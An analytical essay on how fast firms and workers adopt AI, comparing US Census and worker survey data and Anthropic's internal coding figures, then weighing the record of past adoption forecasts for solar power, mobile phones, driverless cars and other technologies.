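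Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can learn little from such figures about what people do with AI. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included having it transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures are more than a year old, and the two surveys measured different things. Their results are compatible if many doctors use AI informally but still make the decisions themselves. Informal use can therefore spread without permission, but that doesn't show that hospitals will soon let AI replace a doctor's judgement.

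Eager adopters can change a whole industry if they can take customers from other firms. Suppose AI-based firms have 5% of a market, and the ratio of their sales to other firms' sales grows by 50% a year. AI-based firms will have half the market in a little over seven years even if no existing firm changes its methods, and sooner if some copy them. This mechanism is weak where customers can't easily switch. For example, a rival air traffic control service can't take over American airspace by using better software.

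The AI Futures Project considers widespread adoption less important than adoption by AI companies, governments and the military. AI companies face few legal restrictions on using their own models internally and have the skills to do so. If this internal use leads to rapid self-improvement, much of the effect could come before most businesses have reorganised. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence from hospitals has little bearing on that claim, but it is relevant to how AI spreads afterwards, because powerful AI inside a few companies does not by itself reorganise the rest of the economy.

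### Whether gradual progress can cause a jump

The last premise requires many firms to reach their adoption threshold at about the same time. The research group MIT FutureTech found that AI has improved gradually across a broad range of text-based work tasks. This is evidence against a single sudden leap in ability, though it doesn't rule out a sudden rise in adoption.

Suppose AI completes 70% of tasks successfully, and the rate rises by five percentage points a year. If the minimum success rates that firms require are spread evenly between 70% and 100%, another sixth of firms will become ready to adopt each year. But if two-thirds of firms require a rate between 90% and 95%, most firms will become ready in the fifth year, even though AI improves at the same pace.

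Firms' requirements might be similar if a regulator sets a common standard or if most jobs consist of many steps that all have to go right. They will vary more if people can correct AI's mistakes. An AI with a general ability to learn on the job could meet many firms' requirements at once. If, as Patel forecasts, this ability improves over several years, adoption is more likely to rise in a series of small jumps than in a single large one.

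Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason to expect gradual effects. As AI automates a task, the task becomes cheaper and people move to work that AI cannot yet do, so there may be no moment at which AI takes over most valuable work. This argument holds only while people can find new work faster than AI learns it. The AI Futures Project agrees that progress will be continuous, but points out that continuous growth can still be extremely fast. If adoption rose smoothly from 10% to 80% in three years, monthly data would show no jump, but a school planning a four-year course would have no time to adapt.

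### Observations that would favour each side

Slow adoption of AI that cannot yet learn a job is consistent with both views. Patel expects it because the AI is inadequate, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it because diffusion is slow regardless. A new benchmark record is not strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor either, since their forecast allows for rapid progress in capabilities.

In a better test, researchers would first place an AI system in firms it had never encountered, give it the documents, software access and feedback that a new employee gets, and compare its work with that of new employees after a month or more. If the AI matched the employees at an affordable price, but firms in lightly regulated industries still took ten years to use it widely, Patel's first step would be wrong. If those firms adopted it within a year or two, Narayanan and Kapoor would have overestimated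 how much organisational change slows diffusion. Slow adoption in hospitals over the same period would still support their claims about law and safety.

Integration time would also help distinguish the explanations. Suppose firms that start with one generation of AI take 15 months to reach routine use, firms that start with the next take ten, and firms that start with the third take six. This would suggest that AI is taking over the integration work, especially if the firms are otherwise similar. If the time then stayed at six months while AI kept improving, the remaining delay would probably come from approvals, agreements or other things that better AI does not supply.

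Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that AI was on course to be able to do essentially all remote jobs by 2027, though with large uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the world in 2027 to look much as it did in 2025. If drop-in workers do not exist by the end of 2027, Aschenbrenner's timing will have been wrong, but the claim that firms would adopt them quickly will remain untested.

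## How fast firms and workers have taken up AI since 2022

If AI had already begun to remove its own adoption bottlenecks, its use should have sped up. The share of American firms using AI has grown at a fairly steady rate since 2023, with no clear acceleration by November 2026. But a firm that occasionally drafts an email with AI counts the same in this measure as one that uses AI for most of its programming. There is better evidence of acceleration in how deeply some software developers use AI.

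### Growth under two versions of the Census question

The main official figures on firms' AI use come from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. From September 2023, it asked businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of firms said yes at first and about 10% did by late 2025. The Bureau sends the survey to about 200,000 firms every two weeks, reaching each firm in its sample of 1.2 million once every 12 weeks. The response rate in late 2025 was about one in ten.

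In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking whether a firm used AI "in any of its business functions", and the share of firms reporting AI use jumped to about 18%. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, by the payments company Ramp, argues that the old question was unclear for software firms, which make no "goods" in the ordinary sense, and missed AI used in finance, sales and customer service.

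Joining the two series would create a large break in autumn 2025, caused by the change in wording. It is safer to calculate the logistic speed, b, separately for each wording, using the same 100% ceiling as for factory electrification.

*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census figures by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts AI use at 17.3% in the first survey with the broader question and 24.6% in the last, 0.88 years later. The ratio of users to non-users rose from 0.209 to 0.326, so b is ln(0.326 / 0.209) / 0.88, or about 0.5 per year. The last figure below for the older question comes from ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption*.

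| Census question | First figure | Last figure | Speed (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7%, September 2023 | 9.7%, around September 2025 | 0.51 |
| AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3%, mid-November 2025 | 24.6%, early October 2026 | 0.50 |

The near-perfect match is partly luck. In 12-week averages, use under the broader question rose by 1.0 percentage point between the first two periods, then by 1.9 and then by 2.5. The corresponding speeds are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. This could be the start of an acceleration, but an earlier spurt that was just as fast did not last. Under the old question, use rose from 6.3% at the end of 2024 to 9.7% some eight months later, a speed of about 0.7.

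The result also depends on the assumed ceiling. If only half of all firms will ever use AI, the speeds under the two questions become 0.55 and 0.69, and growth seems to have picked up. Adoption is still too far below the ceiling for the figures to show which ceiling is right, but they do rule out a jump like the one in home working in 2020.

### A misread chart and a new name for AI

In September 2025, Torsten Sløk, chief economist at Apollo Global Management, published a chart of the Census figures by firm size, using a six-survey moving average. It showed that AI use among firms with more than 250 employees had fallen from nearly 14% to 12%. Sløk called this a slowdown. In the Fortune article *‘Human skills’ are at a premium again*, Lichtenberg (2025) called it a "reversal" and linked it to companies' disappointment in AI. A finance professor quoted by ITPro suggested reconsidering trillions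 of dollars of planned AI investment. But ITPro also wrote that the fall might be temporary, and that firms might not count AI used in marketing or administration as "producing goods or services".

The fall was also small given how few firms responded. Figures in Allen imply that only about 440 firms of this size answered each survey in late 2025. If a similar number answered that summer, the standard error is about 1.6 points for one survey and about 0.7 for an average of six. A two-point drop is somewhat more than chance would usually produce, but Sløk measured from the highest point on the chart, which makes a drop look more significant than it is.

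*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) updates the chart and shows that AI use among large firms rose from an average of around 30% in the first six surveys with the broader question to 40.7% in the six ending in early October 2026. That is a speed of about 0.7, faster than for firms as a whole. Nobody can check whether the figure under the old question would have recovered, because the Census Bureau stopped asking it two months after the chart appeared.

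Forecasters in 2025 could have compared the chart with a survey of workers. Every quarter, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask a national sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 whether they use generative AI for their jobs. The share who said yes rose from 35.1% in the second quarter of 2025 to 37.4% in the third and 40.7% in the fourth, during and just after the supposed retreat (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*).

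The same survey now also shows a fall. In July, Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* that 45.2% of workers had used it in May 2026. The share was 40.5% in August, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. Each survey had roughly 4,500 respondents, not all of them employed, so a drop of nearly five points is hard to attribute to sampling error alone. But the drop covers only one quarter, and a smaller one in late 2024 was followed by six increases in a row. The measured speed also depends heavily on the dates chosen. It is about 0.4 from November 2024 to May 2026, but 0.16 from August 2024 to August 2026.

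A second change of wording has since made the Census figures harder to interpret. On 19 October 2026, following an executive order by President Trump, the Bureau began asking firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. The first two surveys with this question put adoption at 24.2% and 25.0%, close to the previous 24.6%. But 13.9% of firms now answer that they do not know, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), up from the 10 to 11% that Allen reports for late 2025. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase. If it did, and all the newly uncertain firms use AI, the survey now understates adoption by about three percentage points.

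### Why surveys gave 18%, 41% and 78%

Allen's figures for late 2025 are that 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI, and 78% of workers were at firms that used AI. These can all be true at once. In an economy with one 91-employee firm that uses AI and nine one-person firms that don't, only 10% of firms use AI, but 91% of workers are at a firm that does. If 45 of the 91 employees use AI themselves, 45% of all workers use it.

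Weighting by employment explains less of the real gap than this example suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* applies it to the Census Bureau's own data, and the share rises from 18% to only 32%. The 78% comes from a separate Atlanta Fed survey, so most of the gap between 18% and 78% must have other causes. Allen suggests that the senior executives the Atlanta Fed surveys may know more about their firms' use of AI than whoever fills in the Census form, but may also feel pressure to report it. Allen also suggests that firms used to the older Census question may still leave out minor uses.

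The worker survey also suggests that firms underreport AI use. In the Census data, firms with 41% of all employees said their staff used AI for work tasks, and the same share of workers in the worker survey said they used generative AI themselves. Both figures could be right only if everyone at those firms used it and nobody elsewhere did, which is very unlikely. Some employees are probably using AI at firms that don't report it, though Allen doubts that hidden use is still a major cause of the differences between surveys.

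Other measures cover narrower groups. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares the Census figure with two of them. In Ramp's payment records, 55.9% of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but these records cover only Ramp's customers and miss free tools. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI, but more than a third of all respondents worked at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

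| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census survey | Firms, each counted once | 18% in December 2025, 25.0% by 1 November 2026 |
| Census survey, weighted | Firms, in proportion to their employees | 32% around the end of 2025 |
| Worker survey | Employed adults who use generative AI | 40.7% in November 2025, 40.5% in August 2026 |
| Atlanta Fed executive survey | Firms, in proportion to their employees | 78% in November 2025 |
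| Ramp | Its business customers that paid for AI | 55.9% in September 2026 |

### How deeply firms and workers use AI

American workers spent 5.3% of their work hours using generative AI in August 2026. The 40.5% who use it spent about 13% of their work time on it, or about five hours of a 40-hour week, assuming they work as many hours as everyone else. Many of them use it only lightly. In November 2025, only 12% of all workers had used it every day of the previous week, according to Allen.

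AI use also varies among people who do the same work. The St. Louis Fed found that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, while at least half use it in only 40% of occupations. A missing capability can't easily explain why one accountant uses AI and another with the same tasks does not. Differences in skill, interest or employers' rules are more likely causes.

Most firms that use AI use it narrowly and have changed little else. The Census Bureau asked about 15 business functions, such as marketing, finance and customer service, and 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer. Tabarrok reports that 64% of adopters had changed nothing about their business to use AI. 15% had trained existing staff, 15% had built new workflows, and just over 1% had hired anyone with AI skills. Most of these firms resemble the Taftville mill, which installed a large electric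 motor but kept its shafts and belts.

Nine in ten executives in *Firm Data on AI* had seen no effect from AI on employment or productivity. When the Census Bureau asked how AI had affected firms' total employment in the previous six months, 95.7% said it had made no difference, up from 94.6% two years earlier. But among firms where AI had taken over some of employees' work, the share saying it had taken over "a large number" of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1%. These firms are only about a tenth of adopters, so in late 2025 very few firms had seen AI take over that many tasks.

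Finance executives were more positive. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 of them, mostly chief financial officers, around the end of 2025. On average, the executives estimated that AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% that year. But the changes in revenue and employment they attributed to AI implied gains of only about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and 0.4% elsewhere. Baslandze and colleagues think the revenue is probably delayed, much as in the J-curve. Executives who had paid for AI may also have overestimated its effects, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

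More than 40% of the firms had not invested in AI by the end of 2025. Their reasons included the immaturity of the technology (42%) and a workforce not yet trained to use it (36%). A forecaster should treat these obstacles differently, because better AI would remove the first for many firms at once, while each firm would still have to train its own workers unless better AI also needed less training to use.

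### The comparison with the personal computer

Harvard University estimates that workplace use of generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time the personal computer took. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) counts from each technology's first mass-market product. If generative AI's first such product was ChatGPT, released in November 2022, it took about three and a half years, compared with about ten for the personal computer.

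Counting from 2020, when developers could use GPT-3, would make generative AI's spread less than twice as fast as the personal computer's. ChatGPT's release is the fairer starting point for comparing mass-market products, but a forecaster who wants to know how long a technology takes to go from working to widely used might reasonably choose the earlier date.

A more serious objection is that the two technologies did not face the same obstacles. In the 1980s, employers had to buy an expensive computer for each desk before workers could use one. A worker today can try a chatbot for free, on a computer and an internet connection that the employer already pays for. Generative AI therefore started with its most expensive complements already in place, as home working did in 2020. Its fast start shows that cheap access speeds up first use, but is weak evidence of how quickly firms will make the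 changes that still cost money.

The comparison also doesn't measure how much people use each technology. A typist or bookkeeper whose employer bought a computer might use it for most of the day, while the average user of generative AI now spends about five hours a week on it. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a month can count as a user. Comparing hours of use would be more informative, and might show a much smaller lead for generative AI.

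### Software development as the likeliest place for a break

Software development has fewer of the obstacles that hold back AI elsewhere. Programmers work with text, and they can often run a program to check it, which catches many mistakes before they do damage. They can connect AI to their own tools without waiting for a specialist, and most software needs no regulator's approval. Coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct programs over many steps) could therefore spread as soon as they became reliable enough to save time.

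At least one company seems to have passed that point. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing, described by Infobae, that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers were contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, and increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing it line by line. Anthropic also estimated, in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That is a logistic speed of about 7 a year, compared with 0.5 for AI use by American firms.

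This is strong evidence that the depth of AI use changed abruptly at Anthropic, but much weaker evidence about other employers. Anthropic sells Claude, employs the people who know it best and has strong reasons to use it early. The 26% figure also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In addition, 45 times as much code doesn't mean 45 times as much useful software. By Amdahl's law, an engineer who spends half the week writing code could at most double the number of projects they finish, even if AI wrote all the code instantly.

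Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test whether AI can do a wider range of computer work. The index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. The odds of success had risen about 27-fold in a little over a year, while the odds that an American firm used AI rose by roughly two-thirds.

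Many of the firms that called AI too immature at the end of 2025 were therefore judging much weaker systems than they could buy a year later. Even so, the best agent scored only 41.3%, so a client would have to check every result and pay someone to redo more than half of the projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21% in Anthropic's own table, so a client using either would have to redo nearly four in five.

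Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs, because the client has already written down what is needed and collected the files, and the freelancer doesn't have to know how the firm works. The index is therefore a better guide to whether AI could replace freelancers on separate projects than to whether it could join a firm as a drop-in worker, where it would also have to learn the unwritten parts of the job.

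### What general adoption figures would miss

A sudden change in programming might hardly affect the figures that most forecasters watch. Tabarrok reports that 13% of firms using generative AI use it for coding, which is about 2% of all firms. These firms already count as adopters, so the Census share of firms using AI would not rise if they all handed their programming to agents tomorrow. In the Information sector, which includes software publishers, 39.7% of firms used AI in May 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found no significant change in that share since December. The sector also includes broadcasters and telephone companies, and many programmers work in other industries, but the result shows that the share of firms using AI can stay flat in a field where how much they use it may be changing fast.

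The headline figure also gives very little weight to the large firms that employ most of the workforce. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, and only 0.9% have 250 or more. In early October 2026, roughly 59% of those large firms did not report using AI. If all of these non-users adopted it at once, the national share would rise by about half a percentage point, less than it sometimes moves between two surveys.

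Hours of use measure depth better, but they can obscure a sudden change in a single occupation. If an occupation that accounts for 1% of all work hours went from using AI for a fifth of those hours to using it for all of them, the national share of work hours spent using AI would rise by 0.8 points. That is smaller than the unexplained fall in the national share from 6.3% to 5.3% between May and August 2026.

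Agents that work unattended create another problem, because the worker survey measures how much of people's own time involves AI. A programmer who spent ten hours a week messaging a chatbot in 2025 might now spend three hours instructing agents that run overnight. The agents would be doing far more of the work, but the programmer's measured use of AI would fall by 70%.

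## How accurate past adoption forecasts have been

The US Census Bureau asks firms how much AI they use now and how much they expect to use six months ahead, so forecasters can already check some predictions about AI adoption. These predictions have been fairly accurate. Longer-range forecasts about other technologies have been much less accurate, and one famous forecast of mobile phone use was more than 100 times too low.

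### Firms' plans for using AI

The Census survey asks firms whether they expect to use AI in six months. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (2026), Highfill and Samuels compared the share of firms that expected to use AI with the share that reported using it six months later, for 2023 to 2026. Their employer, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports in a summary titled *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* that firms' predictions were within two percentage points of the outcome on average, although accuracy varied greatly between industries. Adoption was slower than firms expected at first, then briefly faster, and more recently close to what they expected.

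An error of two percentage points is large when few firms use AI. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to the news site TechInformed's report on the paper. The share started at 3.7%, so firms expected it to reach about 4.7%, and it reached about 4.2%. They were off by only half a percentage point, but they had expected nearly twice the growth that occurred. A forecast of no change would have been about as accurate.

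Firms' plans later became better predictors of AI use. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use was in line with this by the end of June. Between October and December 2025, just over a fifth of firms said they would be using AI half a year later, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the expected share at 22% for a slightly later period. TechInformed reports that actual use was just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026. The table compares these plans with a forecast of no change and with a logistic curve that continues at its earlier speed.

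| Forecast for | Firms' plans | No change | Logistic curve | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | About 4.7% | 3.7% | – | About 4.2% |
| End of June 2025 | About 9% | 6.3% | 7.7% | About 9% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 20–22% | 18% | 22% | Just over 21% |

Firms' plans correctly predicted that adoption would speed up in early 2025, but the curve based on past adoption did not. Over the following winter, adoption grew at about its usual speed, so the curve was as accurate as the plans. Two comparisons are weak evidence, but the pattern makes sense because plans can reflect software choices that firms have already made and that don't yet appear in adoption figures.

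National figures can be accurate even when those for individual industries are further off. Firms in finance and in professional services underestimated how fast AI use would grow in their own sectors between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Predictions from the months before November 2025 can't be checked because the survey question changed that month. Highfill and Samuels think firms may be learning to predict their own use, but want more years of data before concluding this.

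The study's greatest limitation is its six-month horizon. Most firms cannot redesign their procedures in that time, and no major bottleneck disappeared for all firms at once during the study. The results therefore show that firms can predict ordinary growth six months ahead, but not whether they could predict a sudden change in the trend.

Highfill and Samuels also looked at whether AI did what firms wanted. They compared the reasons early adopters gave in a 2019 survey for using AI in 2016–18 with later figures for each industry. Productivity grew faster in industries where firms had wanted to expand their range of goods or services, but labour's contribution to growth did not fall significantly where they had wanted to automate work. Industry averages are too coarse to show whether individual firms got what they wanted, but on this evidence firms can predict their use of AI better than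 its effects.

### Solar power and mobile phones

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, is well known for underestimating solar power. *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (pv magazine, 2018) describes the main scenario of the agency's 2018 outlook, in which annual additions of solar capacity worldwide decline steadily to 90 gigawatts by 2035. In 2024 the world added 593 gigawatts, more than six times the scenario's figure for 2035.

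Much of the error came from assuming that annual solar additions would stay about level. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a chart in which the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra compared the IEA's projections with actual installations. Every year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest figures, which corrected the previous year's error, but it kept the same assumption about later years. If additions actually grow by 30% a year, a flat forecast of annual additions is too low by a factor of 3.7 after five years.

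The IEA may also have overestimated the future cost of solar power. The Energy Watch Group, which campaigns for renewable energy, argued that the IEA's projected costs for 2021 were about what solar and wind power already cost several years earlier. RenewEconomy quotes the group's estimate that costs were falling by 5 to 10% a year, which would cut them by 23 to 41% in five years.

In the IEA's defence, its long-range scenarios show what would happen under particular policies, and governments later adopted stronger ones. But the agency has also raised its shorter-range forecasts substantially. By December 2022 it expected 76% more growth in renewable energy than it had two years before (Gabbatiss, 2022, *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*). The IEA attributed the latest upward revision partly to new policies.

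Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer studied every International Energy Agency outlook from 1993 to 2022. In a pv magazine column, they report that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but that it consistently underestimated solar power. Even its most ambitious scenario in 2022, which reached net-zero emissions, had annual solar additions peaking at 657 gigawatts in 2040, and the world reached 90% of that level in 2024.

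The IEA failed to forecast that solar power would keep growing as it had. No single bottleneck suddenly disappeared. Solar became cheaper year after year, which made it worth installing in more places, much as cheaper reapers became worthwhile on smaller farms. A forecaster who extended the past percentage growth would have come much closer than the IEA did.

Percentage growth is still not a safe assumption. In October 2025 the IEA cut its forecast for renewables by 5%, citing lower solar additions. It expected about 3,600 gigawatts of new solar capacity between 2025 and 2030, including nearly 600 in 2025, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). That averages 600 a year if both 2025 and 2030 are counted, so the agency again expects roughly flat additions. Lopez and colleagues expect 1,000 gigawatts a year by 2030 at the latest. The IEA's past errors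 are a reason to doubt its forecast, but a forecast of flat additions will eventually be right for any technology that approaches its ceiling.

The mobile phone forecast is even more famous, but its origin is unclear. The usual story is that the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T around 1980 that there would be only 900,000 mobile phone users by 2000. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* gives this as a US figure, while So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* (2024) gives it as a worldwide one. A company history, WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History*, doesn't mention McKinsey and attributes the number to a document that AT&T filed with the Federal Communications Commission. None of these accounts reproduces the original forecast, but WINLAB's is more specific because it identifies both the document's author and its recipient, so it is safer to attribute the number to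 AT&T and treat McKinsey's role as unconfirmed.

The United States had 109 million mobile phone users in 2000, so AT&T's number was 121 times too low. A better documented forecast was also far too low. Time's *In 1980, Motorola Had No Idea Where the Phone Market Would Be* reproduces figures from a November 1980 trade magazine, in which Motorola predicted 207,399 phones in ten large American markets in 2000. It is unclear whether this meant sales or users. But even if those markets had only a tenth of the country's users, the forecast was about 50 times too low.

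These forecasters were looking at expensive car phones with poor coverage. In 1984 a phone still cost $2,500, or $4,000 for a portable one (Leinster, 1984, *Mobile phones hot new industry*). According to Time, Motorola did not foresee how mass production would reduce prices, or how the break-up of AT&T would increase competition. The forecasters thus treated several temporary obstacles as permanent, and no single event removed them all.

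Later forecasts were much closer. Leinster expected nearly a million subscribers by 1990, about as many as AT&T had expected by 2000. RCR Wireless' *Recapping the first 15 years of cellular* cites a forecast of 25 million by 1997; the actual number was about 55 million. The consultancy Technology Futures, Inc. (1998) extended the growth pattern of the previous years and predicted 92 million for 2000, only 16% too low. Its task was much easier because it was forecasting a few years ahead for a technology that a quarter of Americans over 14 already used.

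AT&T's forecast was also useful to one investor despite its enormous error. Craig McCaw, who ran a cable television company, came across it in 1981 and decided that 900,000 subscribers would make a good business. He began buying mobile phone licences for $4.50 per person living in the area they covered. By 1989 his company was paying $350 per person. A forecast can therefore be far too low and still support the right decision, if any higher number would have led to the same decision.

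### Driverless cars and radiologists

Forecasts of driverless cars were too optimistic. In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have a fully autonomous car, without a steering wheel, in commercial ride-hailing service in 2021. A month later John Zimmer, a co-founder of Lyft, predicted in the essay *The Third Transportation Revolution* that autonomous cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In 2021 Ford had no such service, and people still drove almost all of Lyft's cars.

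These predictions relied on prototypes that could already handle ordinary traffic. But as Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) explains, developers also had to prepare cars for rare situations, such as a box falling off a lorry. Ordinary driving produces few examples of these. A car that handles 99% of trips can look nearly finished even though most of the engineering may remain.

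A 2021 forecast that driverless cars would never work would also have been wrong. By November 2026 the driverless taxi company Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). That is about one ride a week for every 700 Americans. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

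Waymo's expansion has had setbacks. On 11 November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from freeways, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Regulators can withdraw permission, which forecasters usually treat as permanent, and a single software fault can affect a whole fleet.

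Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists also looks mistaken now. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but employs 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made the prediction, which is growth of about 5% a year for nine years. One hospital group can grow by taking patients from others, so this figure is weak evidence about radiologists' jobs nationally. But it shows that an employer can adopt AI heavily and still need more of the people AI was supposed to replace. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction.

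The carmakers and ride-hailing companies expected the technology to arrive sooner than it did, whereas Hinton wrongly assumed that a machine that read scans better than radiologists would put them out of work. That would follow only if reading scans were most of the job and cheaper readings didn't lead doctors to order more scans.

### Colour television and world energy

Curve-based forecasts also have a mixed record. Frank Bass tested his model on colour television, using a few years of early sales. In a 1969 article, he predicted that American sales would peak in 1968 at 6.7 million sets, while manufacturers expected growth to last longer. Sales did peak in 1968, at about six million, and had fallen by 1970.

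But sales soon recovered and by the early 1970s were well above the 1968 level. Bass's model covers only first purchases, so it cannot represent families who replace a set or buy a second one. A manufacturer who used the forecast to plan factory construction in 1968 would have avoided some unused capacity, but would have built too few factories if it took the peak as permanent. Bass also had so few observations that his success may owe something to luck, since small errors can easily change a fitted ceiling.

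In the 1970s the physicist Cesare Marchetti and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, working at a research institute in Austria, extended Fisher and Pry's method to several technologies at once. They treated wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as competitors for the world's energy market. In their model, each source gains share along a logistic curve, peaks, and then loses share to newer sources. The curves fitted about a century of data very well.

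Marchetti expected coal to dwindle to a minor source, gas to become dominant and nuclear power to follow it. But coal supplied about a quarter of the world's commercial energy in 2000, and about as much in the early 2020s. Gas also supplied only about a quarter. China's rapid growth relied on coal, and many Western countries stopped building nuclear plants.

Marchetti's forecast failed because it assumed that a fuel that had begun to lose its market would keep losing it at the same rate. That was true while the countries using the most energy were moving away from coal, but a good fit to their past could not show what a fast-growing country with large coal reserves would choose. Bass's and Marchetti's curves both fit the data well. Bass's forecast looked only a few years ahead and failed when people began to buy television sets for other reasons. Marchetti's covered decades, in which much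 more could change.

### What systematic reviews have found

These cases are a poor guide to how often forecasts fail, because people remember them for being so wrong. AT&T's forecast of 900,000 phones is much better known than Technology Futures' forecast, which was only 16% too low. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) describes how writers who think long-range forecasting works list a few successes, while those who think it is impossible list a few failures.

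Famous failures can also mislead people about whether forecasts are more often too low or too high. Forecasts that underestimated phones or solar panels are easier to remember than those that overestimated products nobody uses, because phones and solar panels are now everywhere. To avoid this bias, researchers have to choose which forecasts to study before they know the results.

George Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, examined American predictions from that period and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Accuracy ranged from 18% for housing to 78% for the best field, according to O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*. Experts were hardly better than other people, even in their own fields. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology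 itself, which fits both Hinton's mistake and the AI results of Highfill and Samuels.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) examined 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. According to Open Philanthropy, eight experts scored each prediction from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 (an absurd mistake), and Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower. Fewer than half of the 100 met this standard, but about 80% of those on computers and communication did. Kahn and Wiener mainly predicted that innovations would appear, so their success with computers does not show that they could have predicted how fast offices would adopt them.

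*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of technology forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate, and quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, but events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when.

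This distinction is useful for bottlenecks because experts may recognise that an obstacle can be overcome but have no good way to predict when. The comparison does not prove that quantitative methods make forecasts more accurate, though. People tend to use these methods for things that are already measured and change fairly smoothly, which are probably easier to predict by any method.

A follow-up study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), collected 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, including the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972). The forecasts covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Analysts could establish the outcome for 435 of them and used 423 in the statistical tests.

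Mullins counted a forecast as successful if it missed the event's actual date by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. A 30-year forecast could be up to nine years early or late and still count as successful.

Forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and forecasts about the economy were the least accurate. Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found no difference between horizons. Two features of the study help explain this result. It had no short forecasts to compare with the long ones, and the 30% rule allowed larger errors for longer forecasts. Equal success rates at 10 and 30 years therefore imply that the 30-year forecasts were off by many more years.

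Both studies found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so simply adding or subtracting a few years would not improve a typical forecast. But the studies covered many different kinds of events, and forecasts in a single field could still be consistently biased, as the IEA's were for solar power.

Muehlhauser, who commissioned the Mullins study, thought it was hard to learn much from any of this research. Most of the original forecasters gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they were overconfident. The forecasts usually could not be compared with a simple alternative, such as a straight line through past data, and Muehlhauser was not convinced by the studies' models of random guessing. Many forecasts were also too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected a central data store with "wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. That could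 have come true in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

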